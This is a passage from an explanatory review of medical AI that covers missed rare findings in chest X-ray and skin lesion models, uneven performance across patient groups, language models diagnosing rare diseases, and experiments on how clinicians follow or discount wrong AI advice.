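Lower thresholds also produce more false alarms. On VinDr-CXR, the number of tail findings flagged per 100 images rose from 4.9 to 38.9. The images contain only 3.7 true tail findings per 100, so at least nine in ten of those flags must be false. Requiring 10% precision instead of 5% gave a better balance, with 18.2 flags per 100 images and a false negative rate of 0.313. On MIMIC-CXR, the 10% requirement raised the number of flags only from 6.4 to 7.1 per 100 images and lowered the false negative rate from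 0.866 to 0.811. That improvement is small, but it adds so few flags that there seems to be little reason to keep the F1 thresholds.

The remaining misses on MIMIC-CXR probably occur because the model ranks positive images too low, which no reasonable threshold can correct. The weighted model's mAP for tail classes was 0.558 on VinDr-CXR but 0.067 on MIMIC-CXR. Rarity accounts for some of this eightfold difference, but the average tail class is less than three times as common in VinDr-CXR test images (0.75%) as in MIMIC-CXR ones (0.28%). Label quality may explain some of the rest, since the MIMIC-CXR labels come from reports. When a patient is wrongly labeled positive, a correct negative prediction counts as a miss.

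### Small patient groups and hidden subtypes

Training data can also include too few patients of a particular kind. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained chest X-ray models on datasets with different proportions of men and women (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*). The models did worse on whichever sex was scarce in training.

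Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured a more direct harm in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. They counted how often a model labelled a patient with a disease as having no finding. This happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, young people and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still for people in two of these groups.

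The scarce group may also be a form of the disease that nobody labelled separately. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020). One of their examples is pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. In a widely used X-ray collection, most images labelled with pneumothorax also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The model detected pneumothorax much better in patients with a drain than in those without one. Its overall score therefore hid its weakness on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

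These studies mostly looked at broad outcomes or fairly common findings. Pham and colleagues examined rare conditions in small patient groups. Suppose 100 of 100,000 training X-rays show a condition and 5% of patients belong to some group. If the condition is equally common in that group, the model has only about five examples of it there, and giving them more weight in training doesn't add any.

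On MIMIC-CXR, the weighted model with F1 thresholds missed 86.6% of tail findings overall and 98.3% in the worst-served age group. The new thresholds lowered the miss rate in every worst-served group, but by less than they lowered the overall rate.

| Missed tail findings, MIMIC-CXR | F1 thresholds | New tail thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Worst-served sex | 91.2% | 79.5% |
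| Worst-served age group | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Worst-served racial group | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Worst-served insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% |

The gap between all patients and the worst-served racial group grew from about 8 to 14 percentage points, even though the rule for choosing thresholds was meant to protect the worst-served group. A correction can therefore help every group but still widen the gaps between them. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the worst result among several small groups will usually look bad even if the model performs equally well for all of them.

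The VinDr-CXR results look much more encouraging. The false negative rate for the worst-served sex fell from 0.705 with the ordinary model to 0.157 with the final one, and the rate for the worst-served age group fell from 0.822 to 0.133. Both final rates are lower than the 0.269 for all patients, even though they describe the worst-served groups. This is probably because the group rates leave out many patients, since only 49% of the test images had usable information on sex and 31% had the patient's age. The final rate for the age group is also very uncertain, with an interval from zero to 0.50.

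Pham and colleagues also tried GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst. On MIMIC-CXR, the model trained this way missed 88.8% of tail findings, slightly more than with ordinary training. A group's average loss depends mainly on common findings, so a method can improve that average without helping group members who have a rare condition.

### Skin lesions

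The same weakness appears with skin images, in a dataset whose imbalance researchers controlled. *MONICA* includes a set of photographs of eight types of skin lesion, from which the researchers removed images until the most common type had 500 times as many as the rarest. Their sampling rule implies about 5,000 training images of the most common type and ten of the rarest. The test set has 100 images of each type.

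| 500-to-1 imbalance | Two most common types | Three middle types | Three rarest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 46.7% | 12.7% |
| Best correction for the rarest types | 63.5% | 55.0% | 46.0% |

With ordinary training, the network correctly classified 12.7% of the rarest lesions, barely more than the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight types. The best correction, which adds more random noise to the scores of rare types during training and then retrains the final layer, raised this to 46.0%. Other methods helped less, and some reduced accuracy on the rarest types. Blending pairs of training images, for example, lowered it to 9.0%.

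The balanced test set understates how many errors the correction would cause in practice. If patients arrived in the same proportions as the training images, about 11 in 1,000 would have one of the three rarest lesions. By a rough calculation from these accuracies, the correction would identify about four more of those 11. It would also misclassify about 120 more of the common lesions, while correctly classifying about 13 more of the middle types. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on which lesions the network confuses, because mistaking a melanoma for a rare harmless lesion could be fatal, while mistaking one harmless mole for another does little damage.

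More data also helped, though less than the correction did. When the imbalance was 100 to 1 and the rarest type had about 50 images, ordinary training reached 38.3% on the three rarest types, and the same correction raised this to 71.3%. The correction added 33 points at both levels of imbalance, and the extra images added about 25 points with or without the correction.

### Large pretrained models

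A large model pretrained on many kinds of data might need fewer examples of each rare condition, but what it learns still depends on the mix of data. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) tests a way of selecting 3D scans for pretraining that leaves out many normal scans and some of the most common findings. The correlation between performance on a finding and how common it was in training was 0.35 for the baseline model, Merlin, and −0.16 for the model trained on the selected scans. This does not mean that the new model was better at rare findings. According to the paper, performance on them held up with a smaller training set, so the correlation may have disappeared partly because common findings lost their advantage.

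In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models diagnose diseases of different rarity. They gave each system a list of a real patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and checked whether its first suggestion was the confirmed genetic diagnosis. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000.

| First suggestion correct | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
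|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the best of eight small models on ultra-rare diseases | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, the best of five medical models | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Algorithm that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The small models were 8 to 25 times as accurate on the less rare diseases as on the ultra-rare ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, the ratio was 2.2. Size seems to account for most of the improvement, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 18.6% of ultra-rare cases right even without reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues compared the versions with and without reasoning on the same cases, reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points. They did not test the leading closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

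The matching algorithm is much simpler than any of the language models. It compares the patient's findings with expert-written profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. Ultra-rare diseases have profiles too, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn about them from many cases, which probably explains why its accuracy hardly fell for these diseases. However, its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too small to be reliable and may be inflated, because some profiles draw on the same publications as the test cases. With the strictest control for this overlap, the algorithm's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell to 5.2%.

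Jiang and colleagues could not establish that a shortage of training text causes the language models' gap. The gap remained when they compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, but they had too few pairs to draw a firm conclusion. They also calculated their headline figures per patient, so diseases with many patients in the collection have a large influence. Counting each disease once reduces the small models' gap to between twofold and sixfold.

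Other tests give much higher accuracies. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system that combines the suggestions of several language models. On 8,567 rare-disease cases, its first suggestion was correct 88.4% of the time once it had follow-up information, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5, a general model from 2025. These accuracies are higher than those Jiang and colleagues found partly because a case with follow-up information contains many more clues than a bare list of findings. At the first visit, the system's top five suggestions included the right diagnosis in only 79.6% of cases, compared with 96.1% at follow-up. How useful such a system is therefore depends on whether someone has already suspected enough to order the right tests.

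Results from images are less encouraging, although the tests so far mostly use weaker models. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open vision-language models on case reports from dermatology journals. The best, Google's MedGemma-27B, named the correct diagnosis in 26.1% of the test cases. The two most frequent diagnoses among the cases are common skin cancers. Doctors usually publish a case because something about it is unusual, so the score reflects performance on difficult cases in general more than on rare diseases.

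Medical training did not always help, either. *MMRareBench* (2026) compares medical models with general-purpose ones on rare diseases. The best medical model scored 6 points below the best open general-purpose model at naming the diagnosis. At combining evidence from several images, it scored more than 29 points below that model and 43.5 points below the best closed model. The paper suggests that training a fairly small model on medical data may improve its recall of common conditions but weaken other abilities.

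The most practical result so far comes from genetics. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that experts used one of the company's reasoning models to reanalyse 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve, and that it produced leads for 18 diagnoses (about 5%). TechInformed reports that, in cases with known answers, the same workflow found the correct gene and variant twice in a row in 48 of 51 cases, and the correct diagnosis twice in a row in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. The model searched each patient's genetic variants and records for a match with published research, and experts then examined its leads. Like the matching algorithm, it could look up a disease, so it did not need data from many patients with the disease.

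An X-ray model has no such reference to draw on when it misses a faint sign. In the tests described here, larger models and better training have narrowed but not closed the gap for rare diseases. The evidence of progress is stronger for written findings and genetic data than for images.

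## How clinicians come to accept wrong AI advice

A radiologist who receives a wrong output can still reject it, because she has the X-ray in front of her. Experiments suggest that the output can shift her estimate towards it, shorten her search for other evidence and change how she interprets what she finds. The support for each effect comes from different studies, most of them small, and no experiment described here followed the whole process in the same clinicians.

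### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a number or suggestion they have already seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, after finding that even irrelevant numbers shifted people's estimates. AI output is usually relevant, so clinicians should give it some weight, but they may also shift towards it when it is wrong.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this pull in 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, which helps laboratories judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. They assessed 20 images alone, and the same 20 two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images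 and made substantial errors on the rest. Across all 560 assisted estimates, the best fit was

$$F = \beta_0 + 0.55\,I + 0.44\,A$$

where $F$ is the final estimate, $I$ is the participant's own earlier estimate, $A$ is the AI's prediction and $\beta_0$ is a constant. When the AI's prediction was 10 points higher, the final estimate was therefore 4.4 points higher on average. The pull was weaker for poor predictions, but it did not disappear.

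A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable, since two independent estimates of equal quality deserve equal weight. The AI's help reduced the participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so whether an estimate falls above or below that threshold often matters most. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a correct answer 38 times.

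Rosbach and colleagues count those 38 cases as automation bias, a rate of 7% of all cases. This fits the range of 6% to 11% in Goddard's review, which is also a share of all cases. But a pathologist who estimates 27% one week might well estimate 24% two weeks later, even without AI. The study had no group that assessed the images twice unaided, so nobody knows how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 26% higher risk of error with faulty decision support, which they attribute to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. Goddard's pooled estimate was also 26%, so this is probably the same result and not a second confirmation.

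Marks on an image can have a similar effect to numbers. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. They read 20 scans with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a normal loop in a vessel. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at that spot in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the software, up from 9 without it.

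Anchoring may not explain all of this. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A doctor can act on wrong advice without believing it, and researchers who record only her recommendation can't know whether she believed the advice.

### Checking less

An output can also lead a clinician to stop looking for other evidence sooner. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and her co-workers, who argued that people with automated aids are less likely to seek out other diagnostic information. The article also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, although they could have checked the heart tracing themselves.

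Reading times give some direct evidence. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the AI's marks before the original scan, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, with a drop at every level of experience. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, so they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed, which makes omission errors more likely. In mammography, radiologists spent less time looking at cancers the AI had failed to flag, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

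A shorter search can be as accurate as a longer one. Kim and colleagues' readers found 97% of the aneurysms with the software and 88% without it, and their specificity stayed at 79%. But every scan in the experiment had at least one AI mark, so the results don't show how carefully readers search when the software marks nothing, which is when stopping early does the most harm.

AI doesn't always save time, either. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions. They took about 4% longer with the predictions. This may be because they saw a list of probabilities, which gave them more to weigh up, whereas Kim and colleagues' readers saw marks that showed them where to look.

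### Discounting contrary evidence

Even clinicians who keep looking at the evidence may not change their minds. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 physicians repeated evidence that an AI was wrong. They asked the physicians to imagine treating an invented disease with a drug still in development. An AI had supposedly classified each patient's sensitivity to the drug as high or low. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to treat each one, and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

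Whichever label patients had, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
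| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the working drug, part of the problem was that the physicians had not collected the evidence they needed. They treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated patients for comparison. Because they treated a larger share of that group than of the other, more of it recovered. Their treatment rates imply recovery rates of about 65% in the "highly sensitive" group and 48% in the other. A physician who tracked only recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was right, even though her own treatment decisions had produced the difference.

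This cannot be the whole explanation, because the average ratings still differed by 20 points for the useless drug, when both groups recovered equally often regardless of treatment. The more often physicians gave the drug to "lowly sensitive" patients, the more effective they thought it was for those patients (a correlation of 0.57). The physicians seem to have credited the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

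Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. They didn't say whether anyone had validated it, and a doctor who knows nothing about a disease might sensibly trust a classification system over her own experience with 60 patients. This is a fair defence of the treatment decisions but a weaker one of the ratings, because the physicians had watched patients recover just as often without the drug. The task also involved treatment rather than diagnosis, and the physicians had none of the history or test results that doctors normally use to question a classification.

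In the experiment with the working drug, physicians also rated the AI's reliability and answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Neither the ratings nor the questionnaire answers predicted how closely their treatment decisions followed the labels, so asking doctors whether they trust AI may be a poor way to find out who is at risk of accepting wrong advice.

### Experience, workload and time pressure

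Experienced readers usually resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, though not always well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, covers the results.

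| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but was still wrong more than half the time.

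The other studies mostly found that AI influenced less experienced people more. In the aneurysm experiment, false marks reduced the number of confident all-clears from 19 to 7 among the least experienced readers and from 18 to 14 among the middle group, but the number stayed at 19 among the most experienced. Rosbach and colleagues found that people with more than 15 years' experience relied less on the AI than those with under five, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than practising physicians did.

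The largest dataset appears to contradict this. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of 140 of the radiologists in their data, which found that the effect of AI varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 100, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without AI all failed to predict who would benefit.

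The two findings are compatible if inexperienced readers both gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice, which is roughly what happened with the aneurysms. The software raised the least experienced group's sensitivity from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the fall could be due to chance. Averaging over right and wrong outputs can hide both changes. The 140 radiologists were also all qualified professionals, whereas Kim and colleagues' least experienced readers had spent a year or less in neuroradiology.

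There is less evidence about workload. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are near the end of a shift. A hospital with reliable software and too few radiologists could easily meet all three conditions.

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving participants a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Participants abandoned correct answers equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assisted estimates each. In those cases, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. But the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and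 the errors varied widely within both.

They also found that reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, using the measure

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

A score of zero means that the participant ignored the AI, and a score of one means that she adopted its answer. But the formula also counts movement away from the AI's prediction. If she first estimated 30%, the AI predicted 50% and she then answered 10%, she still gets a score of 0.33. Hurried people give less consistent answers, so their scores could rise without the AI having any more influence.

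Separate regressions for hurried and unhurried estimates avoid this problem, and in these the AI's weight was also higher under time pressure, at 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. But if time pressure made participants' first estimates less consistent, that alone would lower the weight on those estimates and could raise the AI's. A somewhat stronger AI influence under time pressure is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

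### How the set-up affects the numbers

Inexperienced mammogram readers were right about 80% of the time when the AI's advice was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong, but this 60-point drop overstates the harm that wrong advice did. Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. If the inexperienced group would have been right 50% of the time unaided, the drop would combine a 30-point gain from correct advice with a 30-point loss from wrong advice.

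In the best-known trial with a language model, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using and questioning AI. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

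Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That figure is an average across all six cases. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, the difference on those was about 28 points.

| Study | How often the advice was wrong | Participants' preparation | Wrong advice compared with |
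|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 mammograms | Ten mammograms with correct advice | Correct advice |
| Kim and colleagues | False marks on 10 of 20 scans | Five scans with correct marks | No AI |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Three practice images | No AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | A 20-hour course on AI | Correct advice |

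Researchers stage this many errors because they need enough of them to study. The error rate then feeds directly into any result expressed as a share of all cases. If $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $r$ the share of those cases that clinicians would get right alone, and $f$ the share of those correct answers that they give up, then

$$\text{correct answers lost per case} = e \times r \times f$$

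With $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, clinicians lose a correct answer in 16% of cases if half of the AI's outputs are wrong, but in only 1.6% if one output in 20 is wrong. A hospital therefore can't expect an overturn rate from an experiment, such as 7%, to hold in its own wards.

The value of $f$ would be more useful, but it probably depends on $e$ too. Clinicians who notice frequent errors will probably become more suspicious, so an experiment with many errors may underestimate how readily people follow the rare mistakes of good software.

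The trust-building cases probably have the opposite effect and raise $f$. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed five correct marks to build confidence in the software. This may still be realistic, because software that performs well for months builds trust in the same way. The change from a perfect record to errors in 30% of cases in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment is unusual. The closest real equivalent might be a model that starts to fail after the hospital buys a new scanner.

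Some evidence from ordinary care suggests a much smaller influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors who had help from a language model with doctors who did not. A classifier trained to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart did little better than chance, so the doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison covered all patients, and if the chatbot was usually right, a few cases in which doctors followed its mistakes would not show up.

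### Automation, or any wrong advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that Qazi and colleagues' result shows the effect of misinformation in general, not of automation. Everyone in the trial could consult a language model, and the groups differed only in whether its recommendations contained errors. Physicians might have done just as badly with the same errors in a textbook or a colleague's note. This criticism of what the trial can prove is correct. Sánchez likewise treats findings from trials without the necessary comparison group only as a signal for further research.

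The same objection applies to the studies in the table, none of which gave a separate group the same wrong advice from a human. Vinas and colleagues did not include such a group either. Their earlier experiments with members of the public gave similar results even though the instructions did not explicitly say that an AI had classified the patients, which suggests that an official-looking label is enough to produce the effect.

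There is weak evidence that people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from another person. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved their answers about 30% of the way towards another person's advice. In other studies, people moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice, and general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI's. The tasks and the advice also differed, so these figures don't show that the source of the advice caused the difference.

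A better test would change only the apparent source of the advice. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a survey experiment with this design, involving 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians assessed descriptions of patients with possible urinary tract infections before and after receiving an additional result. The researchers randomly presented that result as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test, with the same accuracy in both cases. Repeating the experiment with deliberately wrong results could settle the dispute over Qazi and colleagues' trial.

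Whether a colleague's wrong advice would also have misled the doctor matters for choosing a remedy, though not for the patient who was misdiagnosed. If doctors accept any plausible recommendation, whatever its source, teaching them how language models fail may help less than teaching them to form their own opinion first. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had already taken a course on AI, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course made them less vulnerable. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a different remedy. Software also reaches far more patients than any one colleague does, so even if doctors are just as likely to accept bad advice from a colleague, bad advice from AI could do more damage.

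### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, radiologists made too little use of the AI. The model had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of them. Combining its predictions optimally with the radiologists' own assessments would have given an AUROC of 0.88. Yet showing radiologists the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, measured against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, whereas giving them the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

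Seeing the AI's predictions moved the clinicians' own probability estimates closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18%. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and fell when it gave an intermediate probability.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues use a model of how people update their beliefs. It takes the logarithm of Bayes' rule for odds, which turns the product into a sum, and adds two weights to allow for human error:

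$$\log\frac{p(\text{present}\mid A,H)}{p(\text{absent}\mid A,H)} = b\,\log\frac{\pi(A\mid \text{present},\tilde H)}{\pi(A\mid \text{absent},\tilde H)} + d\,\log\frac{\pi(\text{present}\mid H)}{\pi(\text{absent}\mid H)}$$

Here $A$ is the AI's output and $H$ is everything the radiologist has learned without it. The left side is the belief she reports after seeing both. On the right, $b$ is the weight she gives the AI's evidence and $d$ is the weight she gives her own.

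The symbol $\tilde H$ stands for how much of her own reading the radiologist takes into account when she interprets the AI's output. Her reading and the AI's output are based on the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps. $\tilde H$ equals $H$ if she fully accounts for this overlap, and is empty if she treats the AI's output as independent of her own reading. A perfect reasoner would account for the overlap and have $b = d = 1$.

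Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from 11,420 assessments in which the same radiologist had judged the same patient with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version ($b = 0.26$, $d = 0.87$), radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and ignored the overlap, treating the evidence as entirely new.

An example shows how these two errors interact. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 20% probability of disease, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's output is four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If this evidence is independent of hers, the correct odds are 1, a probability of 50%. With the estimated weights, and leaving out the model's constant term, her odds become

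$$0.25^{0.87} \times 4^{0.26} \approx 0.43$$

which is a probability of 30%. She should have moved 30 points and moved only 10. But now suppose that the AI was reacting to a faint shadow that she had already taken into account, so that its output tells her nothing new. The correct probability is still 20%, and the same move to 30% is now too large.

A clinician who ignores the overlap between the signs she has seen and those the AI used can revise her estimate in the wrong direction. If the signs she has already seen would normally lead the AI to give a probability of 70%, an output of 30% should make her less worried, even though 30% sounds worrying for a rare disease.

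Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' assessments by how treating the AI as independent would affect the weight of its evidence, and compared accuracy with and without the AI.

| Treating the AI as independent would | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Give its evidence the right strength or too little | 24.7% | 11.1 points lower |
| Exaggerate its evidence | 53.8% | 3.3 points higher |
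| Reverse the direction of its evidence | 21.5% | 4.3 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes cancel out almost exactly, which would explain why the AI had no effect on average. Some of the improvement in the top row may be chance, because radiologists who happened to give a bad answer the first time would tend to do better on a second reading anyway. This effect can't explain why middling AI predictions reduced accuracy, because those comparisons grouped patients by the AI's output, not the radiologists' answers.

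Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, but the versions of the model that allow for overlap fitted far worse. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues used a different machine learning method to estimate the evidence and reached the same conclusions.

The low weight may be partly reasonable. A clinician who knows that the AI has seen the same image, but can't tell how much its evidence overlaps with hers, might discount all of it. When the model allows for overlap and for evidence about other conditions, the estimate of $b$ rises to 0.49. This is still well below 1, so caution about overlap can't explain all of the underreliance.

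### Overreliance and underreliance together

These studies disagree partly because they define automation bias differently. Agarwal and colleagues use the term only when $b$ is greater than $d$, meaning that a person gives the AI's evidence more weight than her own, and their radiologists showed the opposite. Goddard and Rosbach count correct answers that people abandon after wrong advice. This can happen even if people give the AI's evidence only a little weight, provided the advice is bad enough or the case is close to the threshold.

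In the later analysis of 140 radiologists, seeing the AI's probability reduced their average error by only 0.7 points when that probability was within 20 points of the truth. When it was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by about 17 points. AI errors that large were very rare, so the harm they caused barely changed the average effect.

A person who gives all AI output the same moderate weight benefits too little from good advice and still suffers some harm from bad advice. The general practitioners in Goddard's experiment fit this description, since they followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study did somewhat better. Poor predictions influenced them less than good ones did, but still led them to abandon some correct answers.

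How much weight clinicians give the AI's advice also depends on the situation. Trainees who have just seen a run of correct marks will probably give it more weight than experienced radiologists who see a list of probabilities. If the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had given the AI less weight in every case, they would have been protected from its rare large mistakes, but would have made even less use of advice that was better than their own judgement. To reduce both kinds of error, clinicians need some way of telling which outputs are wrong.

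## When the model misses a rare condition and the clinician follows

To reject a wrong output, a clinician has to notice the signs that contradict it. This is harder when the condition is rare, because people often overlook things they seldom find. The patients the model is most likely to miss may therefore also be the ones a clinician would miss working alone.

### People miss rare targets too

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in a long series of displays. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did, according to Kunar (2022) in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later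 studies that found it with baggage X-rays, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

One explanation is that when people rarely find a target, they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Wanting stronger evidence is like raising a model's decision threshold, and it is partly sensible, since the same faint shadow is less likely to be a cancer when cancer is rare. Stopping early is worse because people can't weigh evidence they haven't looked at.

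Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine screening work of 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the women on their lists had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during routine screening.

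The two readings differed in setting as well as prevalence, since one was real clinical work and the other was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would, if anything, try harder for real patients. That is plausible, but a busy clinic also has interruptions and queues. The radiologists saw marks from the detection software of the time in both settings, so the marks alone did not remove the difference in results.

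### Computer marks on rare cancers

Few experiments vary both how rare a condition is and whether the AI is right about it. Drew and colleagues varied both, but with letters instead of patients. They asked people to find a T among many Ls, and according to Kunar, wrong computer marks did more harm when the T was rare.

Kunar's own experiments kept the prevalence at 10%. In one, 20 students with no training in radiology each judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer she had pasted in. A red box correctly marked 60 of the cancers, another 20 had a box in the wrong place, and the last 20 had no box. The students missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers but 29% of cancers overall, which implies that they missed at least 40% of those that the software marked in the wrong place or not at all.

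The students did worst on cancers with no box. A misplaced box may have prompted them to keep looking. The scoring may also have raised their results when the box was misplaced, because a student who mistook the boxed area for a cancer got credit for finding the real one.

In a separate session, the same students answered before the boxes appeared and again afterwards. Some students did this session first and others did it second. They missed 21% of cancers this way. The improvement came from the images with misplaced boxes, while the change for unmarked cancers could easily have been chance. But the students missed more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

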